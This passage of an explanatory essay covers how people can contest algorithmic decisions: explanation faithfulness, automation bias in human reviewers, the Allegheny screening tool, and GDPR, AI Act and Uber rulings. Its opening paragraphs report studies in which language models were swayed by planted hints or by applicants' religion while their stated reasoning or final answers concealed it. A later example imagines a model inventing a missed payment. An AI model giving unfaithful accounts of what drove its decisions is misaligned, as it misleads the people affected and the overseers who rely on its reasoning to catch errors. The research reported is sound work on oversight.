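Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on twelve reasoning models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The overall figure depends on how the reasoning is judged, since a second method gave 82.6 percent for the same texts.

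An applicant would probably receive the model's final answer but not its reasoning. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the hint appeared in 93 percent of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. A bank employee who can read the reasoning could therefore learn about an influence that the customer's letter leaves out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that eleven newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, still followed simple hints, often without disclosing them.

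In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions, which are closer to real decisions than exam questions with planted hints. They made two versions of each file that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of their writing. They flagged an attribute as a hidden factor if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs with different outcomes.

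All seven models had at least one hidden factor. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their file mentioned a minority religion, but it cited religion in only about 12 percent of the pairs in which the decision changed. In one pair, it called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio in the other. An applicant who received the first explanation might have spent a year paying off debts because of it.

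The effects were small, at 6 percentage points or less, and the hidden effects of gender and race all favoured women and minorities. A language model wrote the paired versions and may sometimes have changed more than the intended attribute, although the researchers discarded 42 percent of the candidate attributes after a quality check. The test could also miss hidden factors, because it counted an attribute as disclosed even if the model being tested mentioned it only to dismiss it as irrelevant.

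Models' explanations are still informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurately when they could read its explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But an explanation can describe most of what drives a model's decisions and still omit the influence of the applicant's religion, which is what she would most need to know to contest a refusal.

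### Readable models and sealed rules

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a complex model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She recommends using models that people can read directly instead of models that need a separate explanation.

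One of her examples is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. On records from Florida, the rule was about as accurate as COMPAS. It is also easy to object to, because anyone can see that it treats young men differently from young women, whereas Eric Loomis could not find out how COMPAS weighted anything. Some tasks, such as judging free text, are harder to reduce to a few lines.

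A readable rule is little help if the organisation publishes one formula and runs another. *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, describes a way to rule this out even if the formula stays secret. For the invented lender, the scheme would work roughly like this:

1. **The lender seals its rule.** Before it decides any applications, it combines the rule with a long random number, turns both into a short code and publishes the code. This is a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from the code, and the lender cannot later find a different rule that fits it.
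2. **It seals the data.** It makes a similar commitment to the data it will use for each applicant.
3. **It decides and attaches a proof.** A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, gives this result. It reveals nothing else about the rule.
4. **Others check the proof.** The applicant can run a program that compares the proof with the published codes. A court or regulator can also order the lender to open the envelope and show it the rule.

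The scheme would stop the lender from secretly using a different rule for each customer. It would also catch some bugs. If the lender had sealed its stated formula but its software counted missed payments twice, the lender could not produce a valid proof for an applicant whose score came out wrong.

However, if the lender had sealed the faulty software, every proof would succeed. A proof based on a missed payment that never happened would also succeed, because the mathematics doesn't check whether the data the lender entered is true. The reason given in the letter needs separate checking too. A lender could seal a rule that uses nationality and then cite the applicant's income in the letter, unless it also had to prove that the rule ignores nationality.

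Above all, the proof cannot show that the rule is good. A rule that deducted 50 points from everyone over six feet tall would pass every check, as long as the lender applied it consistently. Even a rule that provably ignores race can disadvantage one group through inputs that correlate with race. Kroll and colleagues, as cited by Slack and colleagues, point out that such bias is hard to detect even in a completely transparent model.

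### True reasons for a wrong decision

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues documented such a case in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, and patients with the highest predicted costs qualified automatically. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients.

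The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, and cost was only a proxy for need. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have worse access to care, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score where patients qualified automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers estimated that closing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

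If a Black patient who did not qualify had asked why, she might have received a perfectly faithful explanation that her predicted costs were too low because she had rarely been to hospital. She could have confirmed this and still not known that the decision was wrong. Her few visits might have reflected trouble getting appointments rather than good health. Obermeyer and colleagues uncovered the problem by comparing the scores of thousands of patients with separate measures of their health. Knowing that the algorithm predicted cost helped them find the cause, but would not by itself have revealed who was missing out on care.

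### Reasons why a decision is correct

The philosophers Anantharaman Muralidharan and Julian Savulescu argued in 2026 that people who want to contest a decision need reasons why it is correct (*justifiability*), not an account of how the algorithm reached it (transparency). They point out that in the health case, knowing that the algorithm relied on predicted cost does not settle whether care should go to the patients with the greatest need or to those who would benefit most.

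Muralidharan and Savulescu's main example is a man with late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years but would ruin his enjoyment of food, which matters more to him. An algorithm recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which happens to correlate with preferences like his. His doctor disagrees, having overlooked how much he cares about food. If he and his doctor learned only how the algorithm reached its recommendation, they might reject good advice because it relied on ethnicity. Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a second algorithm that would instead generate an argument for palliative care based on the man's own values. This argument need not describe what the first algorithm did.

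This is convincing for the loan applicant who missed a payment while she was in hospital. She already knows she lost 10 points for it, but she needs to know why a payment missed for that reason should count against her, and the lender may find it has no good answer.

A program built to defend decisions may also defend wrong ones. Muralidharan and Savulescu accept this risk, but reply that a genuine reason still counts even if people sometimes fall for bad ones, and that organisations should make the underlying algorithm as reliable as possible. They also think people are better at finding mistakes in someone else's argument than at constructing a sound one. An argument for a wrong decision, they add, must contain a factual error or a faulty step, which an expert could catch. How often people do catch such mistakes has to be tested by experiment.

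However, some wrong decisions have a justification with no mistake in it. Muralidharan and Savulescu describe Sam, a Black loan applicant with a credit score of 680. The bank refuses him because his score is below 720, but it typically refuses similar white applicants only if they score below 660. Either cutoff would be reasonable if the bank used it for everyone, so the letter explaining Sam's refusal contains no false fact or faulty step. The letter is a cover story like the one in Le Merrer and Trédan's proof, except that nobody needs to have intended it.

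Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that the bank treats Sam unfairly. They argue that regular audits should catch this by checking whether justifications are consistent across cases. Such audits could work without anyone reading the model's code, but they would do so by revealing that the cutoff depends on race, which is a fact about how the bank reaches its decisions. Sam could not learn this from his own letter, however well the bank justified its decision.

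A misapplied rule is just as easy to defend. If software counts a missed payment twice and wrongly refuses an applicant who should have scored 65, the lender can still write a fluent letter arguing that people who miss payments are a poor risk, and many loan officers would agree. Only someone who recalculated the score would discover that the lender had broken its own rule.

The argument also has trouble with factors the law forbids. Muralidharan and Savulescu hold that an algorithm can use race as a predictor without being procedurally unfair, though the outcome may still be unjust. They compare this to cheaper car insurance for women, who are safer drivers on average. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums. Under that ruling, a man's premium can match his risk and still be illegal because the insurer took his sex into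 account. To challenge it, he needs to know what went into the calculation. Muralidharan and Savulescu could reply that the ban is one of the standards a correct decision has to meet. But then whether the premium is correct depends partly on how the insurer calculated it, and a justification that leaves this out is incomplete.

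## Whether people notice when the algorithm is wrong

A reviewer can miss a fault even when she has the data, the rule and a truthful explanation. Premise 4 of the practical argument is that she will look closely enough to notice it. Researchers test this premise by giving people computer advice that is sometimes wrong and measuring how often they reject it, with and without information about how the computer produced the advice.

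### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known result, which is discouraging. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and most participants also had a model to help. One model used only floor area and bathrooms, adding $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom. Another used eight inputs. With each model, some participants saw the weights and others saw only the resulting price. In the first two experiments, a control group had no model.

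The weights show that the model adds $350,000 for a third bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment of 726 square feet, so it prices such an apartment far too high. The researchers put an apartment like this at the end of the test. They had expected people who could see the weights to be better at correcting the price.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the model's weights did worse, staying closer to its inflated price. The average estimates of the four groups with a model ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, according to the version published in 2021. People who saw the weights also stayed closer to the model's price when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

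Participants understood the simple model. When they had to guess the price it would predict, those who knew its two weights were off by $132,000 on average, and the other groups by $206,000 or more. But knowing how the model worked did not help them notice when it was wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people busy with the model's numbers pay less attention to the apartment. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When people priced every apartment themselves before seeing any model, showing the weights no longer did any harm. In the last experiment, showing the weights did harm again, except among people who also saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

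The last experiment used only the two-input model, and it is a little surprising that two weights would overload anyone. Perhaps people trust a model more once they understand it, but the evidence is mixed, since participants reported more confidence in the simple transparent model in the first experiment but not in the second. Participants also received a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50, so nobody earned more by checking more carefully. Professional reviewers might do better, but it is no longer safe to assume that showing them the rule will help.

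The researchers had found the flaw by reading the weights, and they chose the odd apartments to exploit it. Like auditors, they had plenty of time and were looking for a weakness in the rule, whereas the participants were trying to price an apartment.

### Automation bias

The test used another apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, to measure *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The model overpriced this apartment too. People who had the model's help made larger errors on it than people who had no model, although both groups could see the floor area and the number of rooms. The model's help made people more accurate on ordinary apartments.

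Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the larger errors to anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. The shift was only partial, since people who used the model still came closer to the real price than the model did.

People can also make the opposite mistake, known as *algorithm aversion*, and ignore a tool that is more accurate than they are. Transparency is sometimes proposed as a remedy for this too. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* with 280 people who predicted a rental scheme's hourly bicycle hires. Showing them charts of the model's logic did not significantly increase the share who chose to use the model, but letting them adjust its predictions did.

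### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Transparency worked better in a factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 workers at a Siemens plant in Switzerland to inspect photographs of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Each worker had a picture of a faultless board and an AI's quality score, from 0 to 100, for each board. Some workers, chosen at random, also got a heatmap showing where the AI had flagged possible defects.

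Workers with heatmaps rejected 96.9 percent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4 percent for workers who saw only the score. They also followed its correct predictions more often (98.6 against 93.5 percent) and were no slower, at about five seconds a board. Almost three-quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone.

Senoner and colleagues then gave 113 American radiologists a similar task, finding lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps again improved overall performance. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without lesions, rose from 79.1 to 83.8 percent. Yet radiologists with heatmaps rejected only 50.8 percent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 percent for those without.

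The radiologists who saw heatmaps improved because they followed correct predictions more often, 82.1 percent of the time instead of 72.4. The heatmaps seem to have made them agree with the AI more, which raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right. A radiologist who agreed with it every time would have reached 82.2 percent, almost as good as the heatmap group, without catching any mistakes. A rise in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that people are noticing errors.

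Participants in both experiments also had very few errors to notice. Judging by its accuracy, the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The radiologists' lower rejection rate may be due to chance, and the factory workers' higher rate might not hold for other kinds of defect.

Still, the difference has a plausible explanation. If the heatmap highlights a speck of dust on a circuit board, the worker can compare that spot with the picture of the faultless board and see that nothing is missing. If it highlights a shadow on a lung, the radiologist knows where to look but still has the hard task of deciding whether the shadow is a lesion.

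### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) had already argued for a general rule that fits this pattern: an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer.

In their clearest example, an AI reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can either trust the report or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it and see within seconds whether it runs through a wall. Computer scientists know many problems like this, whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take a very long time to work out whether three colours are enough to colour every point in a network so that no two connected points match, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

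A passage from a trusted source can do the same for a factual question, because the reader can see whether it contains the answer. In such cases it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully shows how the AI reached its answer, because the reader can check the answer directly, for example by seeing that a path leads out of the maze.

However, this check may only be able to confirm that there is an exit, not that there isn't one. A path that hits a wall shows that the AI's explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way out. And if the AI's answer is that there is no exit, it has no path to draw.

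Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the AI's explanations let people verify its answers. They looked for *complementary performance*, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. All five results with explanations that allowed verification showed it. Of the other 24, 21 did not, and the remaining three showed it even when people worked with the AI without explanations.

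This split is almost too clean, since Fok and Weld classified the studies themselves after seeing the results, and they accept that verifiability is usually a matter of degree. Complementary performance is also a high bar, because an explanation could help people catch more errors without helping them outperform the AI. But the rule made sense of a confusing set of findings, and the results of the factory experiment, which came out a year later, are consistent with it.

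*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with the task against those of relying on the AI, whereas earlier research had often blamed overreliance (agreeing with an AI that is wrong) on ingrained habits of thought. In their studies, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake.

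A simplified version of this reasoning shows what it would mean for the loan officer. She checks a recommendation if

chance that it is wrong × value to her of catching the error > cost of checking

Suppose one recommendation in fifty is wrong, and catching an error is worth an hour of a loan officer's time. Checking each file is then worth 60 / 50 = 1.2 minutes. If she has to phone the credit bureau to confirm a missed payment, which takes fifteen minutes, she will trust the computer. If the screen shows the bank's payment record next to the entry, she can compare the two in thirty seconds, so she will check. An explanation that takes three minutes to read and doesn't spare her the phone call gives her even less reason to check.

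Raising the stakes would also help, but not much. Even if catching an error were worth two hours to her, a check would be worth only 2.4 minutes, far short of fifteen. More accurate software would lead her to check less. With one error in five hundred recommendations, a check at the original stakes is worth about seven seconds, so she would stop making even the thirty-second comparison. On this account, reviewers of very accurate systems will miss most of the remaining errors unless checking takes almost no time or somebody requires it.

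### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Most of the decisions that people want to contest are harder to verify than the solution to a maze. When a judge sees a defendant's risk score, no one can know yet whether the defendant will commit another crime within two years. A lender that rejects a loan applicant will never find out whether she would have repaid.

Explanations of such scores usually list the factors that counted most. In Fok and Weld's table, the results on lending, pretrial detention and reoffending come from explanations of this kind, and in none of them did people and the algorithm together do better than either alone. A judge who learns that a defendant's age and earlier arrests raised his score may find this reasonable or unreasonable, but she has no answer to check the score against. If the factors match her intuition, she may become more confident without good reason. If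 they don't, Fok and Weld suggest she will often explain the difference away.

A forecast can also turn out wrong without anyone having made a mistake. If a lender correctly estimates that each of a hundred people has a 10 percent chance of defaulting and approves them all, about ten will default. No reviewer could have picked out those ten from a correct list of the factors behind the estimates.

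People can still check for some of the errors behind a forecast. The loan officer cannot look up whether the applicant would repay, but she can compare the missed payment with a bank record. If the score were itemised, she could also see that the software had deducted 20 points for it instead of 10. Explanations are more likely to help people catch false entries and misapplied rules than to help them tell whether someone is a poor risk. Even then, the explanations have to include the evidence and the arithmetic, which a list of the most important factors leaves out.

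### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania let researchers study the same question with real decisions. Call workers at Allegheny County's child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which displays a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or that someone will report the child again. If the removal score for any child was 18 or more, the tool marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

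For more than a year, many of the tool's scores were wrong because some database queries returned zeros where the family's records contained other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports on which workers had a free choice. Most differences were small, but some were large.

The workers considered more than the displayed score when deciding which reports to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have had a higher score and about 30 percent of the rest. These decisions look good, because when workers investigated a report in this range whose score was too low, the county later offered the family services more than half the time, compared with 15 percent for the other reports.

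Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) repeated the analysis in a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, with controls for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker. They separated two forms of automation bias. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as pilots in highly automated cockpits have sometimes done. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a false alarm, like a doctor who orders an unnecessary invasive test because software recommended it.

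The workers largely avoided errors of omission. About 2,850 reports should have carried the mandatory flag, but nearly 1,960 of them did not. Workers investigated those reports about as often as the ones that were flagged.

Workers may have been more vulnerable to false alarms. The tool wrongly flagged 41 reports as mandatory, and workers seemed to investigate these more often than similar reports without a flag, although fewer of the investigations led to services. Forty-one cases are too few to be sure. The earlier paper was more favourable. It found that workers investigated 57 percent of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66 percent of flagged cases overall. Both accounts could be true if a wrong flag is less persuasive than a correct one but more persuasive than none. Workers also needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a flagged report, which may have discouraged them from doing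 so even when they doubted the score.

The fault did not affect families at random, which makes the results harder to interpret. Families whose scores were too low were at higher risk than families with the same recalculated score and no error. The workers may have been responding to that extra risk, which they could hear on the phone, without suspecting the score. Neither paper shows that any worker realised the software was broken. But if the workers had followed the displayed scores blindly, they would have missed many of these families.

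### Seeing the case instead of the model

Allegheny's workers saw the tool's score, but no weights, reasons or list of inputs. But they knew what the caller had said and had direct access to the county's records, which still contained the correct information. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

Suppose a caller reports a child left alone overnight, and the family has four earlier reports on file. A faulty query returns zero, so the tool displays a 12 instead of an 18. A worker who opens the family's record will see the four reports and may decide to investigate whatever the score is, without needing to know how the model weights earlier reports. A worker who has the model's full formula but not the record could confirm that the tool calculated 12 correctly from its inputs, and would dismiss the call with more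 confidence.

The study therefore supports giving reviewers access to the facts of a case more than access to the model. The loan officer is in a weaker position than the Allegheny workers if her only evidence is the file that produced the score. To catch the false missed payment, she needs something the software did not use, such as a bank statement or a conversation with the applicant.

De-Arteaga and colleagues considered what would have happened if the tool had explained its scores. Workers might have discovered the fault, because a display reading "earlier reports: 0" would have contradicted a thick case file. Or they might have trusted the convenient summary and stopped opening the records. The apartment experiments make the second possibility more plausible. Displaying the inputs with links to the original records would probably be safer than displaying the weights, but nobody tested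 either in Allegheny. It is also unclear whether workers who joined after the tool was introduced would do as well as those who had worked without it.

A newer study may help explain why the workers coped better with scores that were wrongly low than with scores that were wrongly high. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of child welfare workers discussing cases and found that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. If Allegheny's workers did the same, they would have noticed a score wrongly raised from 12 to 18, but when an error lowered an 18 to a 12, they would have relied on the call and the records, as they had before 2016.

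### Generative AI as an adviser

Most of these experiments used scores and simple predictions. A reviewer today may instead get a recommendation from a language model, with several paragraphs of argument.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people using AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The gap was 0.23 times the typical spread of individual results (Hedges' g = −0.23), which is a loss of 2.3 points on a test where people's scores typically vary by 10 points. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

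In October 2026, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro et al., 2026). They used AI agents to find and code 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people without it (g = 0.53). They still did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35), so the problem has persisted with more capable AI.

On average, people working with an AI do not outperform the AI alone. This suggests that they often fail to tell good advice from bad, because if they could do so reliably, they would follow the AI when it was right, overrule it when it was wrong, and do better than the AI alone. The evidence is indirect, because the experiments also measured things like speed and creative quality. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone.

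The update's one encouraging result for transparency is that people gained more from AI that provided explanations than from AI that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and warn that the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. The gains were also measured against people working alone, so the extra gain may have come from people following a usually correct AI more often, as the radiologists' gain did.

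Two studies in Fok and Weld's older collection suggest that an interactive exchange with the AI might work better. In both, people who answered multiple-choice questions this way outperformed both the AI and people working alone. In another study, people who answered questions about long documents with the help of an AI's written arguments did not. Two studies are limited evidence, but a reviewer who can ask "where in the file does it say that?" is closer to checking an answer than one who reads a finished argument.

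A language model that recommends refusing a loan could quote the line in the applicant's file behind each of its claims, and the loan officer could look up each quotation in a few seconds. This would let her catch a missed payment that the model had invented, but not a letter from the hospital that it had left out, because every quotation would still be accurate. To find the letter, she would have to read the file herself, which is probably the work the model was meant to save her.

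## Who can overturn a decision, and how often they do

A loan officer who notices a fault must also be able to act on it. Premise 5 of the practical argument is that someone has the power to change the decision and a reason to use that power. This person may be a reviewer who sees the case before the decision takes effect, an employee who reconsiders it after a complaint, or a judge. Legislators have done much more to grant this power than to give people a reason to use it.

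### Rights to a human decision

In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR bars organisations from making decisions about people solely by computer if the decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

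The person who reviews the decision works for the organisation that made it. If the invented lender's computer refuses an applicant, she can insist that an employee look at her file. But Article 22 does not require that employee to be independent, and he may refuse her again.

The rights also apply only if the decision was fully automated, so an organisation might try to avoid them by having an employee review the score before issuing a refusal. The SCHUFA ruling makes this harder, because a credit agency's score itself counts as the automated decision if the employee relies heavily on it. Stewart points out that the ruling did not address whether people may test the system that scored them.

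Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These rules do not let a refused applicant demand that the overseer look at her case. Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the decision, but no right to a new one.

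Most of these duties are not yet in force because the EU postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include many used in credit, hiring, education and welfare.

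The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The amended Article 113, which sets the timetable, does not postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those do not apply until December 2027. An applicant who invoked Article 86 today could expect a dispute over whether it covers any systems yet.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate package, also called the Digital Omnibus, to amend the GDPR. The proposal would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Negotiations start only once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise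 privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

Britain loosened its rules with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which lets a company justify many automated decisions by its own legitimate interests. EU law does not allow this. In return, the company must tell people about the decisions and let them contest the results, including through human review. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) compares the two regimes. Colorado's SB 26-189 (2026) combines data correction with an appeal and human review, which is sensible because a reviewer who rereads an uncorrected file will probably reach the same result.

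Australia chose to require only disclosure. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty does not give people a new right of appeal or an explanation of any individual result. Under Robodebt, people might have learned from such a policy that a computer was using their tax records, but they would still have had to find their old payslips to dispute a debt.

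### Uber's reviewers

The main question in Uber's long dispute with its drivers was whether humans had really taken part in its decisions. Uber closed four drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. It said that software had only flagged the drivers, and that a specialised team had then investigated. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. The Amsterdam district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam district court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

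In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, explains that Uber had described its procedure but not how its employees had influenced these decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for drivers whom the Kraków team had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently. Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

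The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. The distinction makes sense because two employees looking at the same fraud alert may add little to it, whereas a driver can explain that a suspicious detour was due to a closed road. An interview gives the reviewer information that the software lacked, though it does not guarantee an open mind.

The ruling also gave companies an incentive to have a human review decisions, because the court held that drivers were entitled to an explanation of the logic only if the decision had been fully automated. Metikoš criticises this reading and notes that the Austrian data protection authority had granted a request for an explanation in 2020 although the decision was only partly automated. Under the Dutch reading, a driver whose case a human reviewed may learn less about the algorithm than one whose case nobody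 reviewed, even if the algorithm was decisive in both. Article 86 of the AI Act should narrow this gap for the systems it covers.

In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied with the April ruling in the drivers' favour. It ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

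In 2020 the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 French Uber drivers. The French regulator, CNIL, worked on it with its Dutch counterpart because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority found that Uber's computers had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, in both cases with a "complete absence of human intervention".

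The fine was almost 2 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to Mills & Reeve. It concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automation. Uber has since stopped the violations but appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

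Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it deactivated 126 across Europe for low ratings in 2021 (reported in Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report). That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, who could not earn through Uber while they waited.

The appeal court dealt with employees who may have done nothing of substance, while the regulator dealt with decisions in which no employee took part. It is much easier to prove that no employee took part. To avoid a similar fine, a company could hire people to approve every suspension, and an outsider would then need evidence of what those people do.

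Some decisions may also be too small and too frequent for anyone to review. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim before the Dutch courts, a foundation argues that Uber breaks Article 22 whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver to offer it to. If the foundation wins, it is hard to see how Uber could have a person review every ride. It would probably have to change the rule its software applies, or rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22 and review only the rides that drivers contest.

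### Officials who keep the computer's answer

One way to find out what reviewers do is to count how often they depart from the algorithm. In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, using a computerised questionnaire about factors such as age, education and readiness to work. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third could expect little. A clerk could change the computer's choice. Jędrzej Niklas reported for the research group AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that clerks had done so in 0.58 percent of cases.

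A low rate of changes limits how many of the algorithm's mistakes the clerks can have corrected. If the algorithm put only 5 percent of people in the wrong profile, and every change the clerks made was right, they still caught less than an eighth of its mistakes. A low rate does not prove that the clerks were careless, since a perfect algorithm would need no changes.

Niklas mentions three reasons why clerks left the profiles alone. They lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors, and assumed that the computer was objective. Fear of trouble can stop even a clerk who thinks a profile is wrong. Suppose she is 80 percent sure that a man belongs in another profile. If she moves him and is right, she gets a little satisfaction, worth 1 point. If she is wrong, her supervisor will ask why she overruled the system, and she loses 5 points. If she leaves him where he is, nobody blames her,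 even if the computer is wrong. Moving him is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2 points to her on average, so she leaves him where he is.

This problem is independent of transparency. Showing the clerk the computer's reasons might raise her confidence from 80 to 90 percent, enough to change her decision here. Supervisors could achieve the same result, probably more cheaply, by asking clerks for a justification whether or not they followed the computer. Poland abolished the system in December 2019 after its constitutional court ruled against it.

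Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software calculates a risk level that determines how much protection the person gets. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low. The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the software's level in 95 percent of cases.

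The 95 percent figure is harder to interpret than the Polish one. It would be an excellent result if the software underestimated the risk in 5 percent of cases and the officers found exactly those. But the officers may equally have raised the level for the wrong women, and the figure alone doesn't show which happened. Separate evidence addresses whether overrides tend to improve decisions.

Still, organisations should record these rates. Uber could not give the Dutch court any figures on what its team had done after hearing from drivers. A company whose reviewers have changed 3 percent of decisions can at least show that they sometimes disagree with the software, and a regulator can then ask to see the files on those decisions.

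### Few appeals and many successes

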